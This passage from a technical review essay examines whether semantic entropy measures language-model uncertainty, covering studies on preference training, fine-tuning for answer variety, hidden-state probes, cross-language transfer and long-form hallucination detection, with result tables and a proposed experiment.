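- If the document corrects a wrong answer, the new answer should score lower than the old one.
- If the model abandons a right answer that the document supports, the new answer should score higher.
- If the answer stays the same and the document is irrelevant, the score should hardly change.

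The existing methods, including semantic entropy, satisfied only two of the rules and broke the other three in most cases. This is limited evidence against the uncertainty interpretation, because some of the rules are poor tests of uncertainty. The rules about changed answers assume that wrong answers are always more uncertain than right ones, which is false when a model is confidently wrong. The rule about supporting documents can't be satisfied when all ten samples already agree, because discrete semantic entropy is then zero and can't fall. The rules about contradictory and irrelevant documents are fairer tests of uncertainty.

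*URAG* (2026), a benchmark for uncertainty in systems that retrieve documents, added ten random documents to the ten that each system had retrieved. Accuracy and certainty fell sharply for most systems on two of three tasks, but not on the task that the underlying model already did well. The random documents didn't remove anything the model had learned, so a loss of certainty doesn't have to mean a loss of knowledge. But accuracy fell too, as the error reading predicts.

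Results from even a well-controlled experiment with passages might not carry over to facts the model has memorised. *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models* (2026) removed attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, to measure how much the output depended on them. The output depended on particular heads in all four benchmarks, but whether this dependence tracked uncertainty differed between answers drawn from a supplied text and answers drawn from memory. The paper attributes this difference to the heads fetching stored facts from other parts of the network whether or not those facts are firmly stored.

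Fine-tuning a model on new facts and then measuring semantic entropy again would test memorised knowledge directly. No published study appears to have done this.

### Varying the evidence when the right uncertainty is known

For real questions, nobody knows how uncertain a model ought to be. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) avoided this problem by using simulated cases. Each case was in one of three states, and the rule that generated the evidence determined the exact posterior, the probability of each state given that evidence. Dixon gave 520 cases to each of two small GPT models and recorded the probabilities they assigned to three answer codes, one per state. The entropy of these probabilities is close to what semantic entropy would be with many samples and only three permitted answers, though it was calculated without sampling.

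This entropy had practically no correlation with the entropy of the exact posterior ($r \approx -0.001$). Yet the models had used the evidence. Dixon assumed that the log odds of a model's answers, $\lambda$, are roughly a linear function of the correct log odds, $\ell$:

$$\lambda = B\,\ell + d$$

Dixon estimated $B$ and $d$ from 240 cases with known posteriors and then reversed the formula to correct the models' probabilities. After the correction, the correlation was 0.742.

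A simple bias can have this effect. Suppose a model choosing between two answers always multiplies the odds of the first by 19. When the evidence leaves the answers equally likely, the model gives them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, with an entropy of 0.20. When the evidence favours the second answer by 95 to 5, the model gives each a probability of 0.5, with an entropy of 0.69. The entropy is higher in the second case, where the evidence is clearer, even though the model's probabilities change whenever the evidence does.

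Dixon also ran the kind of control that the experiment with trivia passages lacked. In 12 cases per model, Dixon replaced one piece of evidence with the alternative that changed the exact posterior most. The corrected probabilities moved in the right direction in 96 per cent of trials for one model and all trials for the other. The replacement shifted the raw probabilities by 0.17 and 0.26, whereas an irrelevant sentence shifted them by only 0.05 and 0.07. Placing the evidence before the definitions of the states added no information, but it moved the estimate beyond the permitted margin in 29 and 19 per cent of trials.

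Dixon's results show that a model's answer probabilities can respond correctly to evidence even when their entropy is useless for measuring how uncertain that evidence should leave someone. The uncertainty interpretation doesn't distinguish between responding correctly to evidence and having entropy that measures this uncertainty. The doubt reading could still be correct, because the models might have held biased beliefs, and Dixon makes no claim about what they believed. The results don't test the ignorance reading, because the model had all the evidence there was in each case.

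### Training that makes answers more alike

A base model has learned only to predict text. The training that turns it into an assistant is the best candidate for changing how varied a model's answers are without changing what it knows. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers, and then use preference training, which raises the probability of the kinds of response that people or a judge prefer. One common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the model on pairs of a preferred and a rejected response. The finished assistant is called an instruct model.

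In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) compared the base and instruct versions of Qwen3 14B on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions. Each version answered every question ten times at temperature 1.

| Qwen3 14B | Questions with a single cluster | Mean clusters | Mean entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.0% | 9.26 | 2.158 |
| Instruct | 28.5% | 3.58 | 0.832 |

The instruct version gave what counted as the same answer ten times on 57 questions, and the base version on two.

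Qwen's developers haven't published the intermediate stages of training, so Liu looked for the cause in two other families whose developers have:

| Family | Stage | Questions with a single cluster | Mean clusters | Mean entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr (Mistral 7B) | Base | 0.0% | 9.28 | 2.170 |
| Zephyr (Mistral 7B) | Supervised fine-tuning | 1.5% | 8.63 | 2.024 |
| Zephyr (Mistral 7B) | DPO | 4.0% | 8.01 | 1.897 |
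| Tulu 3 (Llama 3.1 8B) | Base | 0.0% | 9.46 | 2.209 |
| Tulu 3 (Llama 3.1 8B) | Supervised fine-tuning | 0.0% | 9.02 | 2.123 |
| Tulu 3 (Llama 3.1 8B) | DPO and reinforcement learning | 0.5% | 9.31 | 2.174 |

Liu concludes that DPO causes the collapse and supervised fine-tuning doesn't, but the figures support this only weakly. In the Zephyr family, 1.5 per cent represents three questions and 4.0 per cent represents eight. The mean number of clusters fell about as much during supervised fine-tuning as during DPO. In the Tulu family, it fell during supervised fine-tuning and then partly recovered.

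The differences between finished models are larger. The sampled answers formed a single cluster on 28.5 per cent of questions for Qwen, 5.5 per cent for Llama 3.2 3B and 1.0 per cent for Mistral 7B. Liu attributes these differences to model size and to how each developer trained its model.

Other evidence also indicates that instruction training tends to narrow a model's output, though not on every measure. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) found that instruction training lowered uncertainty about individual tokens and about whole responses in nearly all the models and tasks tested. A third measure of the range of possible outputs fell in mathematics, programming and sentence completion but could rise in open-ended tasks.

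### How much of the change is in meaning

Liu's main method doesn't compare meanings. It splits each answer into pairs of neighbouring characters and merges two answers if they share enough of them. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of pairs, the condition is

$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} \ge 0.4$$

Two answers can fail this condition because they phrase the same fact differently, which may be why the base models reach nine clusters out of a possible ten. All the comparisons between training stages and between model families use this method, so they show that the text of the answers became more alike, but not how much semantic entropy fell.

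Other clustering methods give very different results, so the choice of method can matter more than the training. On all 790 questions that Liu used, text overlap put every sample into one cluster for 40 per cent of questions, and an embedding model did so for 79 per cent. On the 200 questions answered by the instruct version of Qwen, text overlap gave 28.5 per cent, while entailment judges, the kind that Kuhn and colleagues used, gave only 6 to 9 per cent. For Mistral 7B, text overlap gave 1.0 per cent, while two embedding models gave 78 and 92 per cent on 50 of the same questions.

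Liu takes the high figures from the two embedding models as independent confirmation that the answers mean the same. But the numbers of clusters the two models found for each question were almost uncorrelated (0.033), so their results largely differed on which questions had varied answers. Some of the figures must also be wrong. The 40 per cent reportedly falls to 28 per cent with a lower threshold for text overlap and rises to 55 per cent with a higher one. Requiring more overlap can only split clusters, so a higher threshold should reduce the share.

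Most of the effect in Qwen disappears when the model can write more. The main comparison stopped each answer after 40 tokens. In a smaller test on 50 questions, the share with a single cluster fell from 32 per cent at 40 tokens to 10 per cent at 100 and 8 per cent at 200, and the mean number of clusters rose from 3.0 to 8.3. Part of this change is again an artefact, because long answers with the same meaning tend to share fewer character pairs. Liu reports that the base version's share stayed near zero at every length, so some difference remains, but the 8 per cent is only four questions.

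### Whether knowledge stayed fixed

Liu compared only the variety of the answers, not their accuracy, so the comparison doesn't establish that the two versions of Qwen know the same facts. If they do, their average entropies of 2.16 and 0.83 can't both be correct measures of what they don't know. That would count against the ignorance reading, at least for comparisons between models.

Instruction training could well have changed what Qwen knows. Its examples may include new facts, and rewarding truthful responses may teach a model which of two conflicting claims to treat as true. The base version's answers can also vary for a reason other than ignorance. It has learned to continue text by all kinds of writers, some of whom believe the misconceptions in TruthfulQA. It could therefore give a superstitious writer's answer in one sample and a doctor's in the next, even if its internal states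 distinguish the truth from the superstition. Its entropy would then overstate its ignorance.

The doubt reading is harder to test this way, because preference training may really make a model more confident. If the instruct version also abstained less often and accepted more bets on its answers, its lower entropy could be an accurate sign of less doubt. Liu didn't test this. If the extra confidence is real, it is often misplaced, because base models lose the calibration that Nakkiran and colleagues found in them after instruction training with reinforcement learning.

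Liu instead explains the pattern by arguing that preference training suppresses differences between whole answers but leaves much of the uncertainty about individual tokens intact. The Zephyr figures don't support this. Between the base model and the final one, average token entropy fell by about a third (from 1.175 to 0.776 nats), while entropy over clusters fell by only an eighth.

For the instruct version of Qwen, token entropy predicted errors on TruthfulQA slightly better than semantic entropy, with an AUROC of 0.60 against 0.50 to 0.55. A small Llama model judged whether answers were correct, and it agreed with the dataset's reference answers in only 77 per cent of cases. Semantic entropy also does poorly on TruthfulQA's misconceptions with other models, so its low AUROC here doesn't show that preference training caused the problem.

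### Rewarding agreement

A developer could also reward agreement directly. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia ten times and answers Sydney six times, Canberra three times and Melbourne once. Each answer's reward is the fraction of the other nine answers that agree with it. Each Sydney answer gets 0.56, each Canberra answer gets 0.22 and the Melbourne answer gets 0, so the average is 0.40. A common kind of reinforcement learning makes answers more likely when their reward is above the group's average, so the model would learn to say Sydney. With enough training, its entropy would approach zero on every question and the AUROC would approach 0.5, even though the model had learned no new facts.

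No published study appears to have run exactly this experiment and then measured semantic entropy. The closest is *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026), which rewards each sampled answer for agreeing with the other samples and for being correct. The training is meant to change the answers so that their agreement becomes a better guide to accuracy. Because it also rewards correctness, it can change both what the model knows and how varied its answers are, so it can't separate the two.

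### Rewarding variety

In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Li, Dai and Li (2026) did the opposite and trained models to phrase answers in more ways. They wanted models to repeat the same wrong output less often, because they had noticed that Llama 3 8B gave identical output in all ten samples for about 12 per cent of its errors on one dataset.

In their version of supervised fine-tuning, each question came with several differently worded answers that all meant the same. In their version of DPO, the preferred response was a list of varied wordings and the rejected response was a repetitive list. Neither kind of training rewarded answers with different meanings. The results on TriviaQA were:

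| Training | Mistral 7B accuracy | AUROC | Llama 3 8B accuracy | AUROC | Qwen2.5 7B accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 0.745 | 69.3% | 0.778 | 58.8% | 0.732 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 62.0% | 0.748 | 55.5% | 0.775 | 48.0% | 0.803 |
| Fine-tuning for variety | 62.8% | 0.770 | 60.8% | 0.807 | 51.8% | 0.805 |
| DPO for variety | 69.0% | 0.761 | 69.5% | 0.816 | 58.8% | 0.807 |

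Both kinds of supervised fine-tuning lowered accuracy, by up to 14 percentage points for Llama, so the models' knowledge probably didn't stay fixed, though they may have lost only the ability to produce some facts. For Qwen, ordinary fine-tuning raised the AUROC almost as much as fine-tuning for variety did, which suggests that most of the gain from fine-tuning for variety had nothing to do with variety.

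DPO is the cleaner test because it left the accuracy of Qwen and Llama practically unchanged. It raised the AUROC by 0.075 for Qwen and 0.038 for Llama. Similar accuracy doesn't prove that the models' knowledge stayed the same, but of these experiments, this one comes closest to changing only the variety of answers. The AUROC also rose for both models on Google searches and on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, by 0.023 to 0.070. For Mistral, it fell on SQuAD from 0.708 to 0.698.

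Fine-tuning a model to vary its wording raised entropy overall, but more on questions the model got wrong, which made errors easier to detect. When Li and colleagues set a threshold that wrongly flagged 20 per cent of right answers, fine-tuning reduced the share of wrong answers it missed from 33.7 to 19.0 per cent on Google searches and from 30.3 to 22.4 per cent on SQuAD. A plausible explanation is that a model that has firmly learned a fact can only rephrase it, while one that hasn't may switch to another answer when it varies its wording.

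If that is right, entropy reveals missing knowledge only when a model already tends to vary its answers. This supports a weaker form of the ignorance reading, in which high entropy can still indicate missing knowledge but low entropy may mean only that training has made the model repetitive. The altered models' errors became easier to predict, which supports the error reading.

Li and colleagues also report that the fine-tuned models' entropy predicted the original models' errors. This may be because the original models lacked the facts and their samples didn't reveal it. But the two versions share most of their training, and many of the same questions are hard for both, so the result could also reflect how hard the questions are in general.

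### Where in the network the signal appears

Researchers can also look for uncertainty inside the network, before sampling turns it into answers. In the survey *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang and colleagues distinguish four points at which a method can read it. At each step the network or the researcher combines information and discards some of it:

$$\text{component updates} \to \text{hidden state} \to \text{token probabilities} \to \text{meanings}$$

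The first step adds up the contributions of the network's parts, the second converts the sum into token probabilities, and the third groups whole answers by meaning. Two different hidden states can therefore produce the same distribution over meanings. Even if the model is uncertain in only one of those states, no score computed from the meanings of its answers can distinguish them.

To find out how much this matters, Liang and colleagues trained classifiers to predict errors. One classifier used only the meanings of the main answer and 20 samples. The others added information from progressively earlier points. The AUROCs were:

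| Information up to | Qwen2.5 7B base, TriviaQA | Qwen2.5 7B instruct, TriviaQA | Qwen2.5 7B base, PopQA | Qwen2.5 7B instruct, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings | 0.884 | 0.871 | 0.909 | 0.922 |
| Token probabilities | 0.893 | 0.884 | 0.906 | 0.929 |
| Hidden state | 0.897 | 0.908 | 0.912 | 0.965 |
| Component updates | 0.901 | 0.910 | 0.921 | 0.960 |

The meanings of the sampled answers alone contain most of the information these classifiers could use. The classifiers predict errors about as well for the instruct version as for the base version, so in this model family, instruction training did little to make sampled answers less useful for predicting errors. That limits how far Liu's result generalises, although the classifiers were trained on labelled errors and semantic entropy isn't.

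The hidden state adds more for the instruct version than for the base version, and it helps most on the model's confident errors. This fits the idea that instruction training can keep some information out of a model's answers while leaving it in the network. But the classifiers show only that the information is there. They could be using signs of question difficulty, and the experiment doesn't show that the model itself uses what they found. *U-Space* (2026), which tracks uncertainty token by token along a few directions in the hidden state, raises a similar concern that answer length may account for much of an uncertainty score's success.

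Changing the hidden state gives stronger evidence than reading it. *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (2026) pushes the hidden state increasingly hard in a chosen direction until the answer changes. An answer that changes after a weak push counts as uncertain. This measure doesn't depend on how varied the samples are, so researchers could apply it to questions with zero entropy. If the model's repeated errors changed more easily than its repeated right answers, zero entropy would be poor evidence that the model is certain. If both were equally hard to change, the model would be as certain of its errors as of its right answers, which would support the doubt reading.

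### The missing experiment

None of these studies changes a model's stored knowledge and the variety of its answers separately. One experiment could do both with invented people, whose birthplaces no model can have learned:

1. Write short texts about 400 invented people that never say where they were born. Train two copies of one open model on all the texts, so that every name is equally familiar to both.
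2. Teach one copy the birthplaces of the first 200 people and the other copy the birthplaces of the remaining 200.
3. Ask both copies where each person was born and compute semantic entropy.
4. Train each copy further on unrelated questions, in one version to repeat its answers and in another to vary them. Ask about the birthplaces again.

Each question then has a copy that has learned the answer and one that hasn't. The wording, the difficulty for other models and the number of right answers are the same for both. Two differences summarise the result for each person:

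$$\Delta_K = SE_{\text{untaught}} - SE_{\text{taught}}, \qquad \Delta_V = SE_{\text{varied}} - SE_{\text{repetitive}}$$

A measure of knowledge should have a large $\Delta_K$ and a $\Delta_V$ close to zero. Researchers would need to check separately that the further training hadn't erased any knowledge of birthplaces, for example by testing whether each copy still ranks the right town above the others in a list. Offering the models bets or a chance to abstain would measure doubt without relying on the samples.

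| Result | What it would count against |
|---|---|
| Untaught copies have no higher entropy than taught ones | The ignorance reading |
| Training for variety changes the entropy but not the birthplaces a copy knows | The ignorance reading, for comparisons between models |
| The same training also changes whether taught or untaught questions have higher entropy | The ignorance reading, even within one model |
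| Training for variety changes the entropy but not how readily a copy bets or abstains | The doubt reading |

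## New subject areas and long answers

Researchers have tested semantic entropy mostly on short factual questions. If it measures a model's uncertainty, it should also predict errors in other subjects, tasks and languages, because a model can be uncertain about anything it writes. A score that predicts errors only because of quirks in one dataset should fail on others.

### What a transfer test can rule out

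A trained error detector may learn that a model is bad at questions about sport, which doesn't help on a dataset without sport questions. Good results on new subjects make it unlikely that a detector's success depends on patterns like this. They are only weak evidence against explanations that apply in every subject, such as question difficulty or a judge that penalises long answers.

AUROC also tests only one aspect of transfer. Researchers usually compute it separately for each dataset, so it doesn't show whether an entropy of 0.9 nats carries the same risk of error in medicine as in football, which matters to anyone who wants to use a single threshold for all questions.

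### Trained classifiers on unfamiliar questions and languages

In the 2024 experiments, Farquhar and colleagues tested their trained classifier on each of five datasets after training it on one of the other four. It predicted errors less well than when it was trained and tested on questions from the same dataset. Semantic entropy needs no training data, so this mismatch couldn't affect it, and it did better than the classifier in both cases.

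This makes it unlikely that semantic entropy relies on features of one dataset, but the simple classifier it was compared with had only 400 training examples and was easy to beat. All five datasets also consist of questions with short answers and a known reference, so the subject changed much more than the task did.

Datta and colleagues found a similar contrast between languages. They translated questions about capitals, countries and official languages from English into German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, and put them to four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They computed semantic entropy from 20 samples at temperature 1, and trained classifiers on the models' internal activations. These are the averages for one kind of classifier on the questions about capitals:

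| Language | Models' accuracy | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, classifier trained in that language | AUROC, classifier trained in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 77% | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| German | 64% | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Hindi | 32% | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Bengali | 28% | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Urdu | 26% | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.52 |

The classifier outperformed semantic entropy when it had training examples in the right language but did worse when it had only English ones. Training it on all five languages together nearly restored its results.

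Datta and colleagues emphasise that accuracy falls much further than the detectors' AUROC. In Urdu, accuracy fell by 51 percentage points and semantic entropy's AUROC fell by 12. But guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, so semantic entropy lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. That isn't far from the models' loss of two-thirds of their accuracy.

Faulty labels may explain much of that loss. A rule marked an answer correct if it contained the reference answer, so it rejected alternative spellings of names. When a person checked 50 of Llama 70B's Hindi answers about capitals, the rule was right on only 80 per cent, compared with 90 per cent in English. The rule marked 56 per cent of Llama's Hindi answers wrong. If all its mistakes were right answers marked wrong, more than a third of the answers it marked wrong were right. Random mistakes at that rate would lower a true AUROC of 0.71,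 Llama's figure in English, to 0.63, close to the 0.62 measured in Hindi.

The translated questions also show that a model can store a fact but fail to produce it in some languages, which the ignorance reading tends to conflate with lacking the fact. Asked for the capital of Irion County, Llama 70B correctly answers Mertzon in English and German, but names Albemarle in Hindi and Harbor Beach in Bengali. If its Hindi answers vary, the high entropy is a sign that it failed to produce the fact, not that the fact is missing.

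A threshold chosen in English might not work in Urdu. When a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters answered questions about capitals, the entropy of the first token averaged 0.33 in English and 1.76 in Urdu. The model gave fewer correct answers in Urdu, but Datta and colleagues also point out that its vocabulary breaks Urdu words into more and rarer pieces, which spreads the probabilities out. These figures are for entropy over tokens, and grouping answers by meaning may remove some of the difference.

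### Seventeen datasets

The broadest comparison is *OpenHalDet*, in which Li and colleagues ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets. They drew five samples per question at temperature 1 and gave the same samples to every detector that needed them. GPT-4o mini marked the answers, and they left out refusals. The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B, with the range for semantic entropy across all the models tested in the last column:

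| Task | Semantic entropy | SelfCheckGPT, entailment version | Perplexity | Trained classifier (SAPLMA) | Semantic entropy, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.59–0.66 |
| Answers from retrieved documents | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Summaries | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.52–0.56 |
| School mathematics | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.51–0.62 |
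| Scientific theorems | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.53–0.62 |
| Programming | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Using software tools | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.58–0.63 |
| Multiple choice in several languages | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.52–0.76 |

Semantic entropy does worse than perplexity on every task except programming, even though perplexity needs only one answer. The classifier had training examples from each dataset, so its lead doesn't show how well it would do on unfamiliar tasks.

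Some of the figures for semantic entropy may be even worse than they look. None of the more than 500 AUROCs in the benchmark's main results is below 0.5, though dozens are close to it. Some should have fallen below 0.5 by chance, so the benchmark probably reverses any score that is worse than guessing. If so, a figure of 0.51 could mean that right answers had slightly higher entropy than wrong ones.

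The mathematics results show why these failures are hard to interpret. From the same five samples, SelfCheckGPT scored 0.81 and semantic entropy scored 0.51. The samples evidently disagreed more when the answer was wrong, but the entropy calculation lost that information, probably because the models wrote out their reasoning. Two full solutions seldom entail each other even when they reach the same number, so nearly every sample would get its own cluster and nearly every problem would get the maximum score.

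*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) reports a much better result for semantic entropy with the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, with an AUROC of 0.85 on MATH, a harder set of problems. So a low figure on a new task isn't good evidence that the model's uncertainty is missing from its samples, but it does weaken the claim that semantic entropy works on any task without adjustment. Someone has to choose which part of the output to compare, and the default choice can be a bad one on unfamiliar tasks.

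### A reversal in small models

In *HalluScan*, Cherif (2026) reports that semantic entropy did slightly worse than chance at identifying wrong answers. Four instruction-following models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters each answered 50 questions from each of three datasets, which gave 600 answers. Semantic entropy, calculated from five samples, was slightly higher for right answers than for wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.473. Cherif reversed the score and reports 0.527. Cherif suggests that small models repeat the same misconception when they are wrong and phrase their answers in more varied ways when they are right.

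I suspect the reversal comes mostly from pooling the datasets. The models got 93 per cent of the TruthfulQA questions wrong but only 2.5 per cent of a set of multiple-choice science questions. If answers to the easy questions varied more, perhaps because the models added different explanations, thousands of comparisons between the two sets would lower semantic entropy's AUROC. Within TruthfulQA, the original score had an AUROC of about 0.55. For Qwen2.5 3B alone, it was 0.69 on TruthfulQA and 0.62 on Google searches, both in the expected direction. It was 0.30 on the multiple-choice questions, but that figure is based on five wrong answers.

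Cherif also tested whether thresholds set on one dataset work on another, using the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged answers that are wrong with the share of wrong answers that get flagged. Thresholds set on TruthfulQA had an average F1 across six detectors of 0.85 on that dataset and 0.06 on the multiple-choice questions. Flagging every answer would have given 0.96 and 0.05. These figures therefore reflect how often the models were wrong on each dataset, and are almost no use for judging the detectors.

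### Why whole long answers can't be compared

Long answers need a different method because two of them almost never mean exactly the same thing. One biography may mention a person's children and another their first job, so neither entails the other. If every sample forms its own cluster, the entropy is the same whether the text is accurate or invented.

Fujikawa and Sato (2026) provide indirect evidence of this in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*. They studied a detector called HaMI, which reads a model's hidden states and can also use the share of samples that mean the same as the answer. On four sets of short questions, adding that share raised HaMI's average AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B from 0.825 to 0.877. They also tested HaMI on answers to LongFact++, a collection of prompts that ask for as much specific detail as possible. These answers were typically about 740 tokens long, and counted as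 hallucinated if at least a tenth of the names, dates and other entities checked had no support on the web. Adding the share made almost no difference on these answers. The AUROC stayed at 0.711 for the smaller Llama model and went from 0.665 to 0.663 for the larger one.

Fujikawa and Sato also tested semantic entropy probes, which are classifiers that Kossen and colleagues designed to predict semantic entropy from hidden states. The probes had AUROCs of 0.49 and 0.53 on the long answers, while detectors trained on correctness labels reached 0.62 to 0.78 and answer length alone reached at most 0.59. These probes predict semantic entropy rather than measure it by sampling, but a classifier can't learn much from a target that is nearly the same for every answer.

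### Claims, questions and new answers

One could resample a long text sentence by sentence, keeping everything before each sentence fixed. Farquhar and colleagues found that the new sentences often covered a different aspect of the person's life, family in one sample and profession in the next. The model was varying the order of its facts, which says little about whether it was sure of them. They therefore turned each passage into a set of short questions:

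1. A language model lists the factual claims in the passage, each as a separate sentence.
2. For each claim, a language model writes six questions that the claim could answer. It sees the preceding text, and its instructions are to avoid yes-or-no questions and not to give the claim's specific facts away.
3. The original model answers each question three times, in as few words as possible. It also sees the preceding text.
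4. The program groups the three new answers together with the original claim, and computes discrete semantic entropy over the four.
5. The claim's score is the average over its six questions.

If $c$ is the claim and $a_{j1}, a_{j2}, a_{j3}$ are the new answers to question $j$, the score is

$$U(c) = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{j=1}^{6} SE\big(c, a_{j1}, a_{j2}, a_{j3}\big)$$

Each entropy is computed from four items, so it can take only five values, from 0 when all four agree to 1.39 when all differ. The method needs 18 new answers per claim, or 126 for a biography with seven claims, plus the calls that write the questions and compare the answers.

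Farquhar and colleagues changed two other rules for this test. They now counted two answers as equivalent if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. They chose DeBERTa as the clustering judge because it gave the highest AUROC on their training data, so labelled examples did influence the method.

The other change sets the entropy to its maximum if more than half of the answers to a question contain a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available". Without this rule, a model that answered "unknown" every time would have a semantic entropy of zero, because its answers wouldn't vary. The rule makes sense for a detector of wrong answers, and it also fits the view that semantic entropy measures doubt, since a refusal is a fairly direct sign of doubt. But some of the method's success may then come from refusals rather than from disagreement among the answers.

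### The biography test of 2024

Farquhar and colleagues tried this method on biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. The researchers checked the biographies' 150 claims by hand and judged 45 false. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than both a version of P(True) and asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. P(True) did slightly better only when the researchers used the scores to discard more than a fifth of the claims.

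The test showed that the method could work on a paragraph, but little more. With 45 false claims and 105 true ones, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.05, so only a large difference between two methods would reliably show which is better. This estimate is too optimistic because it treats the claims as independent. If GPT-4 mixes in facts about a namesake, several claims in the same biography will be wrong together, and there were only 21 biographies. The test also covered only one model, now long superseded, and one kind of text.

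### New ways for answers to vary

Splitting the text into claims removes variation in what the model mentions, but the added steps introduce other variation. Farquhar and colleagues say that writing the questions is the main source of errors in the procedure. Suppose a biography claims that a chemist was born in Leeds. The question "Where was she born?" tests that claim, but "What is known about her early life?" has many correct answers, and a model that is certain about Leeds might give four different ones. If the other five questions all score zero, this one raises the claim's average to 0.23, and the score doesn't show that the question caused the increase.

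A claim can also become unclear when it is taken out of its passage. "She won the prize again two years later" is hard to interpret without the sentence before it, so the procedure shows the model the preceding text. But that text may contain mistakes, such as an invented degree from Leeds. The model may then name Leeds every time it is asked where the chemist lived as a student. Its answers would agree because they all rely on the same mistake, and the entropy would be low.

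### Whether the score still concerns the original text

The original claim is only one of the four items in each entropy, and the formula doesn't treat it differently from the rest. This has an odd consequence when the model changes its mind:

| Original claim | New answers | New answers that disagree with the claim | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds | Leeds, Leeds, York | 1 of 3 | 0.56 |
| York | Leeds, Leeds, York | 2 of 3 | 0.69 |
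| York | Leeds, Leeds, Leeds | 3 of 3 | 0.56 |

A claim the model contradicts every time it is asked again gets the same score as one it mostly repeats. The score measures how mixed the four items are, but a reader wants to know whether the claim on the page is reliable. SelfCheckGPT, which checks each sentence against new samples, would give the first and last rows very different scores.

Even without this problem, the new answers come from a different task than the original text. A model may name the right birthplace whenever someone asks for it directly and still write the wrong one in the middle of a long biography. Low entropy would then correctly describe its answers to the question, but the sentence in the biography would still be false. A long-answer score therefore measures, at best, how unsure the model is about a fact when asked, which may differ from how unsure it was when it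 wrote the text.

### Invented names and dates

Obeso and colleagues ran a much larger test than the one on 21 biographies. They had models write detailed texts about people, science, court cases and other topics, and used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to mark each name, date, citation or similar entity as supported or not. They compared a long-text version of semantic entropy with two kinds of probe, which are classifiers trained to estimate whether each token belongs to an invented entity. A linear probe only reads the model's hidden states, while a LoRA probe also trains a small set of extra weights inside the model. Token entropy needs no training and no extra samples.

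| Test | Model | Semantic entropy | Token entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long texts on many topics) | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.719 | 0.742 | 0.854 | 0.894 |
| LongFact (long texts on many topics) | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.714 | 0.712 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.654 | 0.665 | 0.856 | 0.896 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.604 | 0.647 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
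| TriviaQA (short answers) | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.910 | 0.938 | 0.918 | 0.965 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.810 | 0.842 | 0.948 | 0.983 |

Semantic entropy predicts errors much less well in long texts than in short answers, and in long texts it does no better than token entropy. It still beats chance, so some link between varied answers and errors remains. But good results on short answers evidently don't guarantee good results on long ones. The probes trained only on short answers also did worse on long texts than those trained on long texts, with an AUROC about 0.10 lower however many examples they had.

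The medical results reverse the 2024 result. The probes did as well on HealthBench as on LongFact, although their training data included no HealthBench prompts, while semantic entropy did worse on HealthBench. Medicine wasn't wholly new to the probes, because their training prompts covered topics such as viral DNA replication. Even so, probes trained on about 25,000 labelled answers apparently learned something more general than a classifier trained on 400.

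Some of the gap may come from errors in the labels. When Obeso and colleagues planted 904 known errors in 100 passages, the annotation method caught 81 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 16 per cent of the unchanged entities. If it makes random mistakes at those rates, even a perfect detector would have a measured AUROC of at most about 0.82. The LoRA probes score about 0.90, so either the method is more accurate on real answers, or the probes, which were trained on its labels, also learned some of its mistakes. Semantic entropy isn't trained on those labels. If the labelling mistakes are random, its measured AUROC of 0.71 would correspond to a true AUROC of at least 0.83. Label errors probably don't explain the whole gap, because the probes also clearly outperform semantic entropy on trivia for the larger model, and short answers are much easier to mark.

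The probes' success also doesn't show that they measure the model's uncertainty better. Obeso and colleagues tested LoRA probes trained on one model on text written by another, and the AUROC usually fell by only 0.02 to 0.04. They conclude that the probes mostly detect features that don't depend on which model wrote the text. For example, a probe may detect that a citation looks invented because the model it runs on has never encountered it, whether or not the model that wrote the citation was uncertain.

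Researchers could test semantic entropy on long answers by swapping in a second model, as with short answers. The second model would answer the questions written from the first model's claims, and researchers would check whether its entropy predicts the first model's errors as well as the first model's own entropy does.
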